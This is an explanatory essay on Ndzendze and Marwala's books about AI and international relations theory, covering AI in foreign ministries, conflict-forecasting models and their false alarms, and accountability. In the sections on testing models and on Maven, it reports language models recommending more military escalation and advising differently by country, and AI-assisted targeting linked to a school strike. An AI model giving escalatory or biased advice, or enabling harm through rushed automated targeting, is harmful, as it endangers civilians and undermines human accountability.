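# Bhaso Ndzendze on AI in diplomacy, foreign policy analysis and international cooperation

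## The two authors, their books and the theories they use

Bhaso Ndzendze is a South African scholar of international relations, the study of how states deal with one another and with the companies and organisations that work across their borders. He has written two books with Tshilidzi Marwala, an engineer who specialises in artificial intelligence (AI), on how AI affects war, trade, diplomacy and the chances of cooperation among governments. They mostly use existing theories and ask how well each one accounts for the new technology.

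AI is only one part of Ndzendze's work. According to his University of Johannesburg staff page, *Prof Bhaso Ndzendze*, his central research question is what territorial disputes mean for Africa's trade, and many of his articles deal with China's relations with African countries. He has also led a research unit at the university on digital policy and the "fourth industrial revolution", a label for AI and the technologies spreading alongside it, such as fast mobile networks and connected sensors. He gave his inaugural lecture as professor on 8 September 2026, according to the University of Johannesburg's *African states are still worth fighting for, political model shows* (2026). The lecture was about sovereignty and war in Africa, which is also the subject of his newest book, *Interstate Wars in Africa*.

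Marwala came to politics from engineering. He studied mechanical engineering, took a doctorate at Cambridge and ran the University of Johannesburg from January 2018 to February 2023, as the United Nations University's *Professor Tshilidzi Marwala* records. His doctorate was on neural networks, the programs loosely modelled on the brain that underlie most current AI. Since March 2023 he has been Rector of the United Nations University, with the rank of UN Under-Secretary-General, so he now works inside the kind of institution that his books with Ndzendze discuss. In an interview for the United Nations' *Use AI responsibly for a better world*, he advised people to use AI but to doubt and check its answers.

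In the earlier of their joint books, *Artificial Intelligence And Emerging Technologies In International Relations*, Marwala and Ndzendze (2021) go issue by issue through war, trade, investment, diplomacy, regional integration and development cooperation. They consider AI together with blockchain, 3D printing and 5G networks, and worry throughout about how unevenly these technologies are spread. They discuss policy options for developing countries and argue for international cooperation.

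In *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories*, Ndzendze and Marwala (2023) examine nine theories in turn, without choosing one as the best. New theories in the field have tended to follow upheavals. For example, the early modern wars of Europe gave rise to thinking about the balance of power, and the independence of former colonies gave rise to postcolonial theory. Ndzendze and Marwala ask whether AI is a similar upheaval and whether it needs its own theory. They leave the final answer to the future, but think the existing theories will serve with some modifications.

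Their answer is modest and hard to refute, because Ndzendze and Marwala never say how much a theory can be revised before it counts as a different theory. The book is more useful where they identify a specific assumption that AI calls into question. Realists, for instance, treat states as nearly the only actors that matter, while private companies build much of the most advanced AI. (Ndzendze and Marwala consider AI itself a tool under human control, not an actor.) Most of their sources date from 2021 or earlier. They report expert opinion that AI with human-like general abilities is decades or even centuries away, and describe systems that struggle outside narrow tasks. Those passages are now out of date, so the theoretical arguments can't rely on them.

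### What the theories claim

Much of the field starts from anarchy, which here means the absence of any authority above states that could compel them to keep agreements. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and tested one in 2006. Other governments could protest and impose sanctions, but no world police force existed to make it keep its promise. Most states still follow most of the rules they agree to, and a good deal of theory is an attempt to explain why.

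Scholars also disagree about whether to look for causes in the individual, the state or the international system, which they call levels of analysis. Eritrea's war with Ethiopia, which began in 1998 over the border area of Badme, can be explained at each level. An individual-level explanation would start with President Isaias Afwerki, who wanted the land and, Ndzendze argues, misjudged how unstable Ethiopia was. A state-level explanation would focus more on the regime than on Isaias. In the lecture that the University of Johannesburg reported, Ndzendze said that very closed dictatorships suffer from bad information because there is no open discussion in the cabinet or the army. At the level of the system, there was no authority above the two countries to prevent the war.

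Ndzendze offers this as an amendment to the political scientist Errol Henderson's argument that African rulers with little popular support keep their armies at home to guard against their own people. Henderson's argument would explain why wars between African states are rare, and Ndzendze's amendment is meant to explain the exceptions. He has only three cases (Somalia's invasion of Ethiopia in 1977, Uganda's invasion of Tanzania in 1978, and Badme), so the pattern is suggestive at best.

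**Realism** is the theory that states under anarchy compete for power and security. Its oldest and standard example is the Greek historian Thucydides' account of the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BCE, which he traced to the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta. The American realist John Mearsheimer, on whom Ndzendze and Marwala rely heavily, assumes that great powers have no authority above them, have weapons that can hurt one another, and cannot be certain of one another's intentions, especially in the future. He also assumes that each wants above all to survive and acts rationally to that end. He concludes that a prudent state will assume the worst and gather as much power as it can. Kenneth Waltz, who founded this structural kind of realism, rejected that conclusion because a state that reaches for too much power is likely to provoke a backlash.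 The two disagree about how other states respond, which the assumptions alone do not settle.

In international relations, **liberalism** is the theory that trade, democracy, institutions and non-state actors can make lasting cooperation possible. Like realists, liberals assume that people and governments follow their own interests, but they expect better results. After 1945, West Germany and Japan grew rich again without returning to conquest. A liberal would credit elected governments and open markets, while a realist would be more likely to point to the American troops stationed in both countries.

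Liberal institutionalists think international bodies help self-interested states cooperate. Ndzendze and Marwala go back to Immanuel Kant's 1795 proposal for a worldwide federation and regard the United Nations as the closest thing to it in practice. They acknowledge that its predecessor, the League of Nations, failed when Japan seized northern China and Italy invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia. The United States had never joined, and Britain and France were unwilling to act. The League had only the force its members provided, which is roughly what a realist would have predicted.

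Economic interdependence is mutual reliance through trade and investment, which is said to make war costly. If a country buys its neighbour's gas and sells it machinery, it would lose both the fuel and the customers by attacking. Scholars call that loss the opportunity cost of conflict. The idea goes back at least to Montesquieu, who wrote in 1748 that peace is the natural effect of trade, and Ndzendze and Marwala think that recent studies support him. It is less clear how trade promotes peace. Erik Gartzke and colleagues, whose 2001 article they discuss, argued that the fear of economic loss sometimes deters small clashes but is too weak to stop large ones. They thought economic ties also let a government show that it is serious before any fighting starts, by cutting those ties at some cost to itself. Their criticism matters here because Ndzendze and Marwala's own argument about automation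 relies on opportunity cost.

Hegemonic stability theory combines realist and liberal ideas. Its supporters hold that one dominant state, the hegemon, keeps the international order open and peaceful, and that its relative decline invites war. A common example is nineteenth-century Britain, whose navy was strong enough to protect trade across the world. Ndzendze and Marwala restate the theory as a testable rule that no war between states should break out in a region, or in the world, as long as its largest economy holds or extends its lead. They illustrate the rule with hypothetical figures, but it fits real history less neatly. George Modelski's list of dominant powers, which they reproduce, has Britain on top from 1815 to 1939, a period that includes the First World War. A defender could reply that Britain was declining relative to other powers well before 1914. That may be right, but then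 the theory needs a way to measure decline without knowing when the war came.

The democratic peace thesis is the claim that democracies never, or hardly ever, fight one another. Ndzendze and Marwala state the strong form, that no two democracies have ever fought a conventional war, though they concede elsewhere that not everyone accepts the thesis. Whether it holds depends largely on how one defines democracy and war.

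In the *monadic* version of democratic peace theory, democracies are more peaceful towards all states. Their leaders need the consent of other branches of government, a decision to go to war takes time to carry out, and voters can remove anyone who starts a reckless war. In the *dyadic* version, democracies are peaceful only towards each other. They expect a fellow democracy to bargain and keep its contracts, whereas a leader can easily present a dictatorship to the public as illegitimate and dangerous. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits the monadic version poorly, since an elected government chose the war, but it is consistent with the dyadic one, because Saddam Hussein's Iraq was not a democracy. Ndzendze and Marwala at one point blur the distinction by describing the monadic claim as one about wars that democracies start "with one another".

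Foreign policy analysis is the study of how governments reach decisions about other states, including the people and domestic pressures involved. Ndzendze's work on Taiwan is an example. In the 2000s and 2010s, several African governments withdrew diplomatic recognition from Taiwan and gave it to China. According to the University of Johannesburg's summary of his research, Ndzendze found that elections were part of the cause, because governments that had to answer to voters came under public pressure to switch.

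Some realists, known as "neoclassical" realists, have moved in the same direction. They want a theory of foreign policy, and they point out that governments rarely get clear signals from abroad. In the 1930s, for example, people in Britain argued for years over whether Germany and Japan were a threat. Neoclassical realists also distinguish the wealth and skill in a country's population from the power its government can use. Ndzendze and Marwala draw on this distinction in the "AI balance of power", a score they propose for comparing two states.

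### Why the authors write from Africa

Ndzendze and Marwala argue that theorists of world politics have drawn their ideas from Europe and North America and have seldom tested them on Africa, or let African events change them. As an example, they quote Waltz's remark, which they take from Henderson, that it would be "ridiculous" to build a theory on small and weak states. W. E. B. Du Bois complained in 1946 that Western scholarship could not explain Africa's affairs, and Henderson was still making much the same complaint in 2015.

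Ndzendze and Marwala consider the obvious objection that AI is a distraction for a field that has not yet come to terms with most of the world. Others have said something similar about poor countries that rush to adopt new technology while they still lack reliable electricity. Ndzendze and Marwala answer that AI development will continue in the meantime, and that countries which consume AI without helping to make it still feel its effects, good and bad. They cite 2018 figures for patents of all kinds that suggest how lopsided invention is. Patent offices in Asia received about two-thirds of the world's applications, while those in Africa, Latin America and Oceania together received 3.3%.

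This is a good reason to study AI's effects on Africa, but a weaker reason to study them through realism and liberalism. The chapter on realism deals mostly with the United States, China and Russia, and the one on liberalism hardly mentions Africa. The chapter on dependency theory, whose supporters see a single world economy that disadvantages poor countries, discusses Africa more. There the authors compare foreign investment with technological readiness in twenty countries, and eight of the ten low scorers are African.

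### Reception

Academic reviewers liked the idea of the 2023 book better than its execution. Nikulin (2024), in *Book Review*, found the approach original but the treatment uneven, with realism covered much more carefully than the critical theories, and thought the authors somewhat overestimated AI's influence. Kaya Yetiş (2024), in *Bhaso Ndzendze & Tshilidzi Marwala, Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories*, called the book seminal and an excellent starting point, but complained that it has few case studies, mostly reviews the theories and does too little to connect them with AI. Arsenault (2023), in *Review*, praised its ambition and its refusal to treat AI as if it were human, but concluded that it "only scratches the surface". Among other gaps, she wrote that the authors do not explain how AI might harm democracy, or how democracies and dictatorships differ in their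 approach to it. This is a little unfair, since they do describe how faked videos could mislead voters about a war, and suggest that open societies attract better engineers while authoritarian governments give developers easier access to personal data. But they give the faked videos only a paragraph and a diagram, and the two kinds of regime a short table and a few sentences, so her broader complaint about depth is fair.

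## AI as a tool for diplomats and foreign ministries

Much of the work in a foreign ministry is reading and writing. Diplomats summarise embassy cables, draft speeches, prepare ministers for meetings and answer citizens who have lost their passports abroad. Ndzendze and Marwala expected AI to help with some of this, although they gave the subject only a few paragraphs.

They divide the uses into analysis and prediction. In analysis, software searches large bodies of data for patterns. They thought this was already common because people are happiest to hand over dull work. Under prediction, they list modelling a complex negotiation in advance, forecasting the other side's positions and tactics, and checking whether states keep their agreements. They add that nobody had yet used AI in these ways, and that prediction programs were not necessarily more accurate than people.

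The book doesn't make clear where this list comes from, because the sentence crediting it is missing a name. The source is probably *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs*, a 2018 report from Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, which the book discusses in its introduction. The book also predicted that governments would adopt AI gradually, pairing it with human analysts on particular tasks. Officials who already trusted their analysts would have little reason to hand whole decisions to an unproven system.

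### What ministries do now

Foreign ministries have mostly adopted AI gradually. Slunkin (*AI-Powered Diplomacy*, 2025) reports that diplomats use it every day to draft speeches, translate, summarise documents and prepare briefings, and that some governments also run statistical forecasts of conflict. At the British Foreign Office, a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate writing) drafts replies to routine e-mails about matters such as lost passports. An officer still approves or edits each draft, but the system leaves staff more time for detentions and evacuations. In 2024, Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced an AI-generated spokesperson, "Victoria Shi", to deliver statements on consular matters.

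Nathaniel Fick, then the American ambassador for cyberspace, had ChatGPT write his talking points for a meeting in 2023 and compared them with his department's. He found the two "close enough to be scary". This is one man's impression, and the two may have been similar partly because talking points are formulaic.

AI is harder to apply to negotiation. Slunkin, a former diplomat, proposes training models on a counterpart's past positions, public statements and negotiating style, so that American diplomats can try out proposals on them first. Later, two AI agents could play both sides thousands of times and recommend the best moves. In his hypothetical example, mentioning a 1963 treaty, together with an offer on oil and a compromise on prisoners, raises the chance of a deal by 34 percent. Such a precise figure would be hard to justify. The simulations would mainly show how the model behaves,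 and two governments usually negotiate a particular dispute only once or a few times, which leaves too few real outcomes to check the figure against.

The Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, built a program that draws on hundreds of past peace treaties to draft ceasefire terms for Ukraine and identify who might wreck them. According to Slunkin, Ukrainian officials and unofficial mediators tried it in late 2024, so the claim that there had been no serious trial is out of date. He does not report whether the program changed anyone's plans.

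*The Role of AI in Modern Diplomacy* (2025), a commentary by Asha Hemrajani and Rick Tan for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes a use of AI that Ndzendze and Marwala did not foresee. During Libya's peace process, the United Nations held anonymous online consultations with up to 1,000 people at a time about security, government and elections. An AI platform showed where participants agreed and disagreed as they answered. It worked on phones with slow connections and could handle Arabic dialects. The platform helped mediators learn what the public wanted, whereas a negotiation simulator would help one side predict the other's moves. It is unclear whether Libya's armed factions felt bound by the public's wishes.

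Neither Slunkin nor RSIS gives an example of AI checking compliance with an agreement. AI could help inspectors search satellite images or trade records, but detecting violations is often not the main difficulty, as North Korea's nuclear test showed.

### The view from Zimbabwe

There is less evidence from poorer countries. In *Rethinking Diplomacy in the Digital Age*, Kazizi, Manyevere and colleagues (2026) studied Zimbabwe's foreign ministry through documents and a thematic analysis of interviews with fifteen diplomats, policymakers and AI experts, chosen deliberately rather than at random. They found hope that AI would help the ministry analyse trade, anticipate crises, translate and write reports. One official thought it could speed up communication with neighbouring countries during disasters such as Cyclone Idai. But they also found that the ministry lacks adequate hardware, software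 and networks, and that its diplomats need training.

Kazizi and colleagues conclude that AI's benefits outweigh its challenges. Their study can't show this, because they asked people what they expected of AI and did not test any system in the ministry. They acknowledge that their choice of participants may have biased the results and that the findings may not apply elsewhere. They cite a measured benefit from South Africa, whose foreign ministry reportedly cut the time needed for country-risk assessments by 40%, but they take that figure from a 2020 publication. Officials know from daily experience whether their computers work, so the interviews are better evidence about the obstacles.

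Kazizi and colleagues suggest that Zimbabwe seek technology from friendly states such as China, Russia and South Africa. This is awkward for a country that wants an independent foreign policy, because a ministry that uses another government's systems to prepare for negotiations may reveal its bargaining position to that government. They also recommend encryption and a national cyber-defence hub, but these would probably protect Zimbabwe better against outsiders than against its supplier.

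### Ambassadors to technology companies

AI has also led diplomats to negotiate with technology companies. Ndzendze and Marwala note that Denmark and the United Kingdom have sent representatives to Silicon Valley to do this, and argue that the work is now part of diplomacy. They think the large companies have made themselves indispensable and can play governments off against one another by moving between countries with different rules. Denmark is a small market, so it has good reason to talk to a company before a dispute begins.

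A realist could object that these companies are less independent than they look. In 2019 Donald Trump restricted exports of American information technology, and the Chinese company Huawei lost the use of Google's Android system. On a matter like that, a Danish diplomat would have done better to talk to the American government than to Google. Still, companies make many decisions without government orders, and a technology ambassador can hope to influence those decisions.

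Foreign ministries are also becoming customers of technology companies. Slunkin wants the State Department to develop its negotiation models with these companies. Diplomats may then have to press for stricter rules on companies whose software they use to draft briefings.

### The Ems telegram

Ndzendze and Marwala use an episode from 1870 as an example of how a new medium can disrupt diplomacy. Spain had offered its throne to a member of the Prussian royal family. France protested that this would upset the balance of power, and the King of Prussia persuaded the candidate to withdraw. But the French emperor, Napoleon III, also wanted a promise that no one from the family would ever be a candidate again. The French ambassador approached the king about this in the spa town of Ems, and the king refused. A telegram summarising the conversation was then sent to the king's chief minister, Otto von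 Bismarck.

Bismarck cut several passages to make the exchange look insulting to France, and gave the shortened text to the press. According to the telegram, the king would now communicate with the ambassador through his adjutant. In German, "Adjutant" meant a high-ranking aide, but the similar French word meant a junior non-commissioned officer. French readers thought the king had deliberately humiliated their ambassador. Within two days of the news reaching Paris, France was heading for war. France lost, and Prussia used the victory to unite most of the German states in an empire.

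Ndzendze and Marwala mention three explanations. Some historians think the telegraph sped up communication so much that confusion was bound to occur, and others think it took the human touch out of diplomacy. A third group blames Bismarck's scheming and Napoleon III's recklessness. Ndzendze and Marwala do not choose among these explanations, and conclude only that new technology can act as a catalyst.

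The cause of the war matters for AI, however. A modern language model could probably explain what an *Adjutant* was, so better translation might have prevented the war if a mistranslation caused it. But if the cause was Bismarck's editing, good translation software would have conveyed the insult more accurately rather than removing it.

The telegraph had been in commercial use for about thirty years by 1870, so its novelty can't explain much. Its speed and the newspapers probably mattered more, because the French public read Bismarck's edited version of the telegram before diplomats could calm things down. Slunkin describes similar pressure today. Diplomats often learn about a crisis from the media, and have hours or even minutes to respond where they once had days or weeks. Bismarck edited a real telegram, but AI can fabricate a video of a foreign official, which Slunkin warns could derail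 negotiations. AI may also help to detect fakes.

### Can AI take over statesmanship?

Ndzendze and Marwala argue that AI will not be able to take complete responsibility for statesmanship, by which they mean government, diplomacy and military affairs. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI works best in constrained settings, and has trouble with open-ended situations, poorly defined problems and abstractions.
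2. Artificial general intelligence, which could reason as broadly as a person, is decades or even centuries away.
3. Statesmanship requires context and intuition, which are harder to build into a machine than a repetitive task is.

The first premise was reasonable in 2021. For instance, face-recognition programs that did well with people facing the camera could struggle when the same people turned sideways. But AI no longer has much trouble with abstractions. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

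Mathematics has an advantage over diplomacy because a computer can check a proof, so the agents can try a huge number of ideas and discard the ones that fail. Nobody can check a peace proposal this way, since the other side may reject it, or accept it and cheat, and the results may take years to appear. A diplomat also can't float 10,000 proposals, because each one reveals something to the other side. The first premise is therefore still partly convincing for poorly defined problems, though less so than in 2021.

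The second premise has aged worst. Slunkin still called general AI "highly speculative" in December 2025, but cited an estimate that it might replace people in most work as early as 2040–45. He thought that AI could reduce foreign ministries to a bare minimum of staff within fifteen to twenty years. In any case, the premise does not support the conclusion that AI will never run a foreign ministry, because if general AI is decades away, it follows only that AI can't do so yet. A government might also hand over decisions to a much more limited system, simply because it is fast and the staff are overworked.

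For the third premise, Ndzendze and Marwala rely on evidence from war, where people have sensed danger because something "didn't seem right", while AI systems struggled with unfamiliar objects. This evidence is only loosely related to diplomacy. Hemrajani and Tan, writing for RSIS, give a closer example: the American opening to China in the 1970s, which relied heavily on the rapport between Henry Kissinger and the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai. They think no algorithm could have reproduced the subtlety of those secret talks. They may be right, but a single successful case isn't enough to show that.

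Language models can now process decades of cables, treaties and speeches, but their input is less likely to include what a minister said in private or what a diplomat's own government would accept. This matters because, as Slunkin points out, diplomats also have to negotiate with their own side.

### Testing the models' advice

Researchers have begun to test what language models recommend in a crisis. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The advice also varied by country, and was often less aggressive for China and Russia than for the United States and the United Kingdom. A ministry that chose a model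 on price could end up with more escalatory advice without realising it.

Newer models have replaced all seven, so these rankings are no longer a good basis for choosing one. It is also unclear what the best score would be. An adviser who always counselled restraint would have served Britain badly in the late 1930s. RSIS cites a Futures Lab finding that a version of Llama chose force in 45 percent of simulations, but again, without the scenarios one can't tell whether this was too often. The differences between countries are more worrying, although some could be legitimate, since states differ in strength and allies. At the least, a ministry could run tests like these before it adopts a model.

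### Accountability

A better case for human judgement holds even if AI is good at the job. Ndzendze and Marwala cite Christof Heyns, a South African professor of human rights law who wrote about armed drones in 2016. Heyns drew on ubuntu, an ethical tradition in many African cultures of understanding people through their relationships with one another. On this view, people should keep control of life-and-death decisions however efficient drones become. Heyns feared that algorithms could bring back "the anonymous exercise of power", which nobody has to justify.

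The passage is in their chapter on critical theories, and they do not connect it with the argument about statesmanship. They should, because its point would hold however much AI improved. A prime minister can lose an election or stand trial, and people she has harmed can demand her reasons. A language model can also give reasons, but it faces no consequences if they are bad. Some of the experts Kazizi and colleagues interviewed in Zimbabwe had related worries. One feared that biased algorithms would influence the country's diplomatic decisions, and another wanted AI systems to be transparent, explainable and accountable.

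Heyns was writing about killing, however, and his argument is much weaker when applied to a lost passport, where an official can correct a mistake the next day. An official who approves whatever appears on the screen is accountable in name only, so officials also need enough time and information to disagree. Accountability is a reason to keep people in charge of decisions about war, sanctions and treaties, but it doesn't require them to do all the preparation by hand.

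If AI systems one day proved much better than ministers at avoiding wars, insisting on human decisions would lead to more deaths. Someone who shares Heyns's view could reply that governments owe people more than efficiency. Others would prefer fewer deaths, and they could not settle that disagreement by testing a model's abilities.

### Maven and the levels of analysis

Ndzendze and Marwala also ask whether AI should count as a fourth level of analysis. They answer that it should not, "at least yet", because it depends on human control at the individual level. In their conclusion they go further, writing that machines can only do what their operators instruct and program them to do. This contradicts their account of AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the world champion at the board game Go in 2017. They explain that it played by continually adapting rather than following pre-programmed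 instructions. They also quote Jennifer Gibson, who argues that computers already make life-and-death decisions in places like Pakistan and Yemen, where algorithms sort intercepted communications to decide who is "suspicious".

Maven, an American programme to bring AI into military operations, is a hard test of their view. The book describes it as the cause of a 2018 protest by Google employees, who did not want their company to help the military analyse drone footage. Google's executives had argued that the company would only automate the analysis. By 2026 the data company Palantir supplied the Maven system, and the system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February.

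One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American officials quoted in the press blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The software reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. The Next Web reported in June that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

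If Amodei is right about the final decision, Maven is still a tool. But 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Many officers may have shared the work, so we can't tell from this figure how long anyone spent on a target. Still, such a high rate suggests that human control could be reduced to a final click. If the head of the company that made the model doesn't know what it did, the kind of accountability that Heyns wanted will be hard to achieve.

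Even so, AI does not need its own level of analysis, because a tool can be among the causes at all three existing levels. An officer who trusted the screen too much would be a cause at the individual level, a military that left old data in its systems would be one at the state level, and the fear of being slower than an enemy would be one at the level of the international system. Scholars did not add a level for nuclear weapons, although these changed world politics enormously. Ndzendze and Marwala's conclusion is sensible, but human control is the wrong reason for it, since AI could escape that control and still fit the three levels. Outsiders can't say how much the individual, state and international causes each contributed at Minab until the Pentagon publishes its findings.

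## Predicting what states will do

Ndzendze and Marwala use "prediction" for several things: anticipating a negotiator's next move, programs that forecast disputes between two states, a score for comparing two states' strength in AI, and expectations that they derive from a theory. Anyone can check a forecast against later events, but a score becomes a prediction only when someone says what should follow from it, and a theory predicts something only if its supporters say in advance what would count against it.

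### The conflict models

For forecasting, the 2023 book draws on Marwala's work with the political scientist Monica Lagazio. In *Militarized Conflict Modeling Using Computational Intelligence*, Marwala and Lagazio (2011) trained several kinds of program on the record of past disputes. They preferred this to game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, which they thought works poorly with more than three players.

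The programs try to predict a "militarised interstate dispute", in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. This covers much more than war, since moving warships towards a rival's coast can be enough. Marwala, Lagazio and Tettey (2007), in *An Integrated Human-Computer System for Controlling Interstate Disputes*, describe the seven facts about a pair of states that go into the models:

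- whether the two are allies
- whether they share a border
- how far apart their capitals are
- whether at least one of them is a major power
- how much stronger the stronger state is, counting population, industry and armed forces
- how democratic the less democratic state is, from −10 to 10
- how much they trade with each other, as a share of the economy that depends on this trade less

A realist would look mainly at the first five, and a liberal at democracy and trade.

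The data come from the Correlates of War project, which collects statistics on international conflict. Each case is one pair of states in one year between 1946 and 1992. The researchers kept only pairs that shared a border or included a major power, because distant, weak states rarely clash. A dispute began in 892 (3.2%) of the remaining 27,737 cases. The researchers left out the later years of continuing disputes because they wanted to predict how disputes start.

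One of their methods, a neural network, multiplies the seven inputs by adjustable weights, passes the sums through ten intermediate units and combines the results into a number between 0 (peace) and 1 (dispute). Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the known cases. Another method, the support vector machine, represents each case as a point in space and finds the boundary that separates disputes from peace by the widest margin. A straight boundary cannot separate the original points, so the method first maps them into a space with more dimensions.

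Disputes are so rare that a program could score well by always predicting peace. To prevent this, Habtemariam, Marwala and Lagazio (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence for Conflict Management*, trained their models on 500 disputes and 500 peaceful cases, then tested them on the remaining cases. Their support vector machine correctly classified about 79% of the peaceful cases and 75% of the disputes, while their neural network correctly classified 74% and 76%. Tettey and Marwala (2007), in *Conflict modelling and knowledge extraction using computational intelligence methods*, reported 77.3% accuracy for a network trained on the same kind of data.

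### Why most of the alarms are false

These percentages are less impressive than they sound. Suppose that 1 pair of states in 100 fights in a given year, and that a model is right 80% of the time, both about pairs that fight and about pairs that don't. Among 10,000 pairs, 100 will fight, and the model correctly predicts 80 of those conflicts. But it also wrongly predicts conflict for 20% of the 9,900 peaceful pairs, which is 1,980. Only 80 of its 2,060 predictions of conflict, or about 4%, are correct.

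In general, if *b* is the share of pairs that fight, *h* the share of those that the model catches, and *f* the share of peaceful pairs that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are true = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are true far more than catching more wars does. If the model in the example caught all 100 wars, still fewer than 5% of its alarms would be true. If it caught 80 wars but wrongly flagged only 1% of peaceful pairs, about 45% of its alarms would be true.

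The real results look much like the invented ones. This is how the better of two neural networks did in the test by Marwala and colleagues:

| | A dispute began | No dispute began |
|---|---|---|
| Network predicted a dispute | 286 | 6,851 |
| Network predicted peace | 106 | 19,494 |

The model raised 7,137 alarms, of which 286 (4%) were correct. Its overall accuracy was 74%, while always predicting peace would have been 98.5% accurate.

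The test was a little unfair to the network because more than half of the disputes had gone into the training set, leaving disputes as only 1.5% of the test cases. At the original rate of 3.2%, the same error rates would make between 8% and 9% of the alarms correct. In another respect, the test was too easy. The researchers picked the training cases at random, so a network might have been trained on India and Pakistan in 1970 and then tested on the same pair in 1971, whereas a real forecaster has no data from the period she is forecasting.

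The network still has some predictive value. A dispute began in 4% of the cases that it flagged and about 0.5% of those that it did not, so an alarm means roughly seven times the risk. An analyst with time to study only some pairs of countries could use the alarms to choose which. But an alarm would be a poor reason to mobilise an army, especially as mobilising may frighten the other side into a war that would not otherwise have happened. Marwala and colleagues admit that the model predicts too many false conflicts, and suggest ignoring low-confidence alarms. That would probably help, but the model would also miss some real disputes, and they do not say how many.

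### From forecasting to control

The researchers hoped to prevent disputes as well as forecast them. In *Modeling and Controlling Interstate Conflict*, Marwala and Lagazio (2007) took the 286 disputes that the network had predicted correctly and searched for changes to the inputs that would turn the prediction into peace. Changing only the trade figure or only the balance of power worked in every case. Changing democracy worked in 90% of cases and changing alliances in 77%. They describe these as the shares of past conflicts that "could have been avoided".

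This doesn't follow, because the experiment changed a number in a program, not relations between two countries. States may trade more because they already get along, in which case forcing two enemies to trade might achieve little. Marwala also recommends increasing "Capability" through military spending. But in the model, Capability is the ratio of the stronger state's power to the weaker's. If both states arm at the same rate, the ratio stays the same, and if the weaker one arms faster, it falls. Marwala and colleagues are more careful, noting that the balance of power takes decades to change, warning against applying the model blindly and leaving the choice of policy to human experts.

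The models also give conflicting results about which factors matter. When Habtemariam and colleagues raised trade to its maximum for every pair of states, their network predicted only 6% fewer conflicts, although raising democracy removed them all. In another experiment, with the same data and a similar network, trade prevented every dispute. The procedures differed somewhat, but the likelier explanation is that the inputs overlap, so a network can rely on different ones and predict about equally well. When Marwala and colleagues left trade out altogether, the chance that the network would rate a random dispute as riskier than a random peaceful case fell only from 82% to 79%. The models are therefore weak evidence for the liberal claim that trade brings peace.

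In their 2023 book, Ndzendze and Marwala report that war is less likely between two equally militarised states, provided that both know they are equal. The earlier papers suggest the opposite. Habtemariam and colleagues found that one-sided power deters conflict, and Marwala and colleagues found that near-equal power makes low trade and weak democracy more dangerous. The discrepancy is odd because the book makes its claim in the chapter on hegemonic stability theory, whose supporters think lopsided power keeps the peace, and the earlier findings fit that view better.

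### Forecasting in 2025 and 2026

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run VIEWS, a system with a similar purpose. According to PRIO's *VIEWS* page, it makes monthly forecasts, up to 36 months ahead, of deaths in conflicts that involve at least one state. These include civil wars, which Marwala and Lagazio's study of pairs of states does not cover. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counted 65 active conflicts in 2025, of which only eight were international.

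For 2026, VIEWS projected the most battle deaths in Ukraine, Palestine/Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria, with about 28,300 in Ukraine, according to PRIO. The first three already had the deadliest violence in 2025, so anyone who assumed that those wars would continue could have named them. Iran is not on the list, although the United States and Israel went to war with it in February. This isn't necessarily a failure, since the list ranks places by expected deaths, not by how likely a new war is to start. But foreign ministries most need warning of new wars, which are harder to forecast than the continuation of existing ones.

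A single figure such as 28,300 also does not show how sure the forecaster is. In 2023 PRIO started a competition in which thirteen teams of researchers forecast a range of possible death tolls with a probability for each. A ministry could use such forecasts to plan for an unlikely but terrible year, which it could not do with a yes-or-no alarm or a single best guess.

Language models might help predict when wars will start. Most of the seven inputs change slowly. For the United States and Iran they would have looked much the same in 2016 as in 2026, so Marwala and Lagazio's models could hardly have explained why war came in one year and not the other. A language model can process speeches, troop reports and news from the past week, but it is difficult to test on past wars because its training data may include their outcomes. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues gave seven models 400 scenarios,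 but they asked what a state should do, not what it would do, so their results do not settle whether language models can make these predictions. A fair comparison would be to record forecasts from VIEWS and a language model in advance, for the same countries and months, and score both in the same way.

### The AI balance of power

In their chapter on realism, Ndzendze and Marwala turn from forecasting disputes to measuring strength. They propose a score, the AI balance of power, for use alongside older measures such as military spending and nuclear stockpiles:

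AI balance of power = (average innovation score + AI patents + technology's share of exports) − the rival's total

The innovation score could come from the World Economic Forum, which rates countries on such things. The patents must have industrial or military uses, belong exclusively to the country and have gone into use within the past ten years. In the book's example, a country has an innovation score of 7, 20 patents and an export share of 50, and its rival's total is 60:

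7 + 20 + 50 − 60 = 17

Ndzendze and Marwala conclude that the country leads by 17, but just before this they write that a positive score means the country is behind. The example must be right, because they subtract the rival's total from the country's own.

More seriously, the formula adds measures in different units, so the measure with the largest numbers determines the result. Suppose country A has an innovation score of 7, 2,000 patents and an export share of 50, while country B has 2, 2,100 and 5. Country A is far ahead on two measures and slightly behind on patents, but the formula gives it 2,057 against country B's 2,107. If we count the same patents in thousands, the totals become 59 and 9.1, and country A leads.

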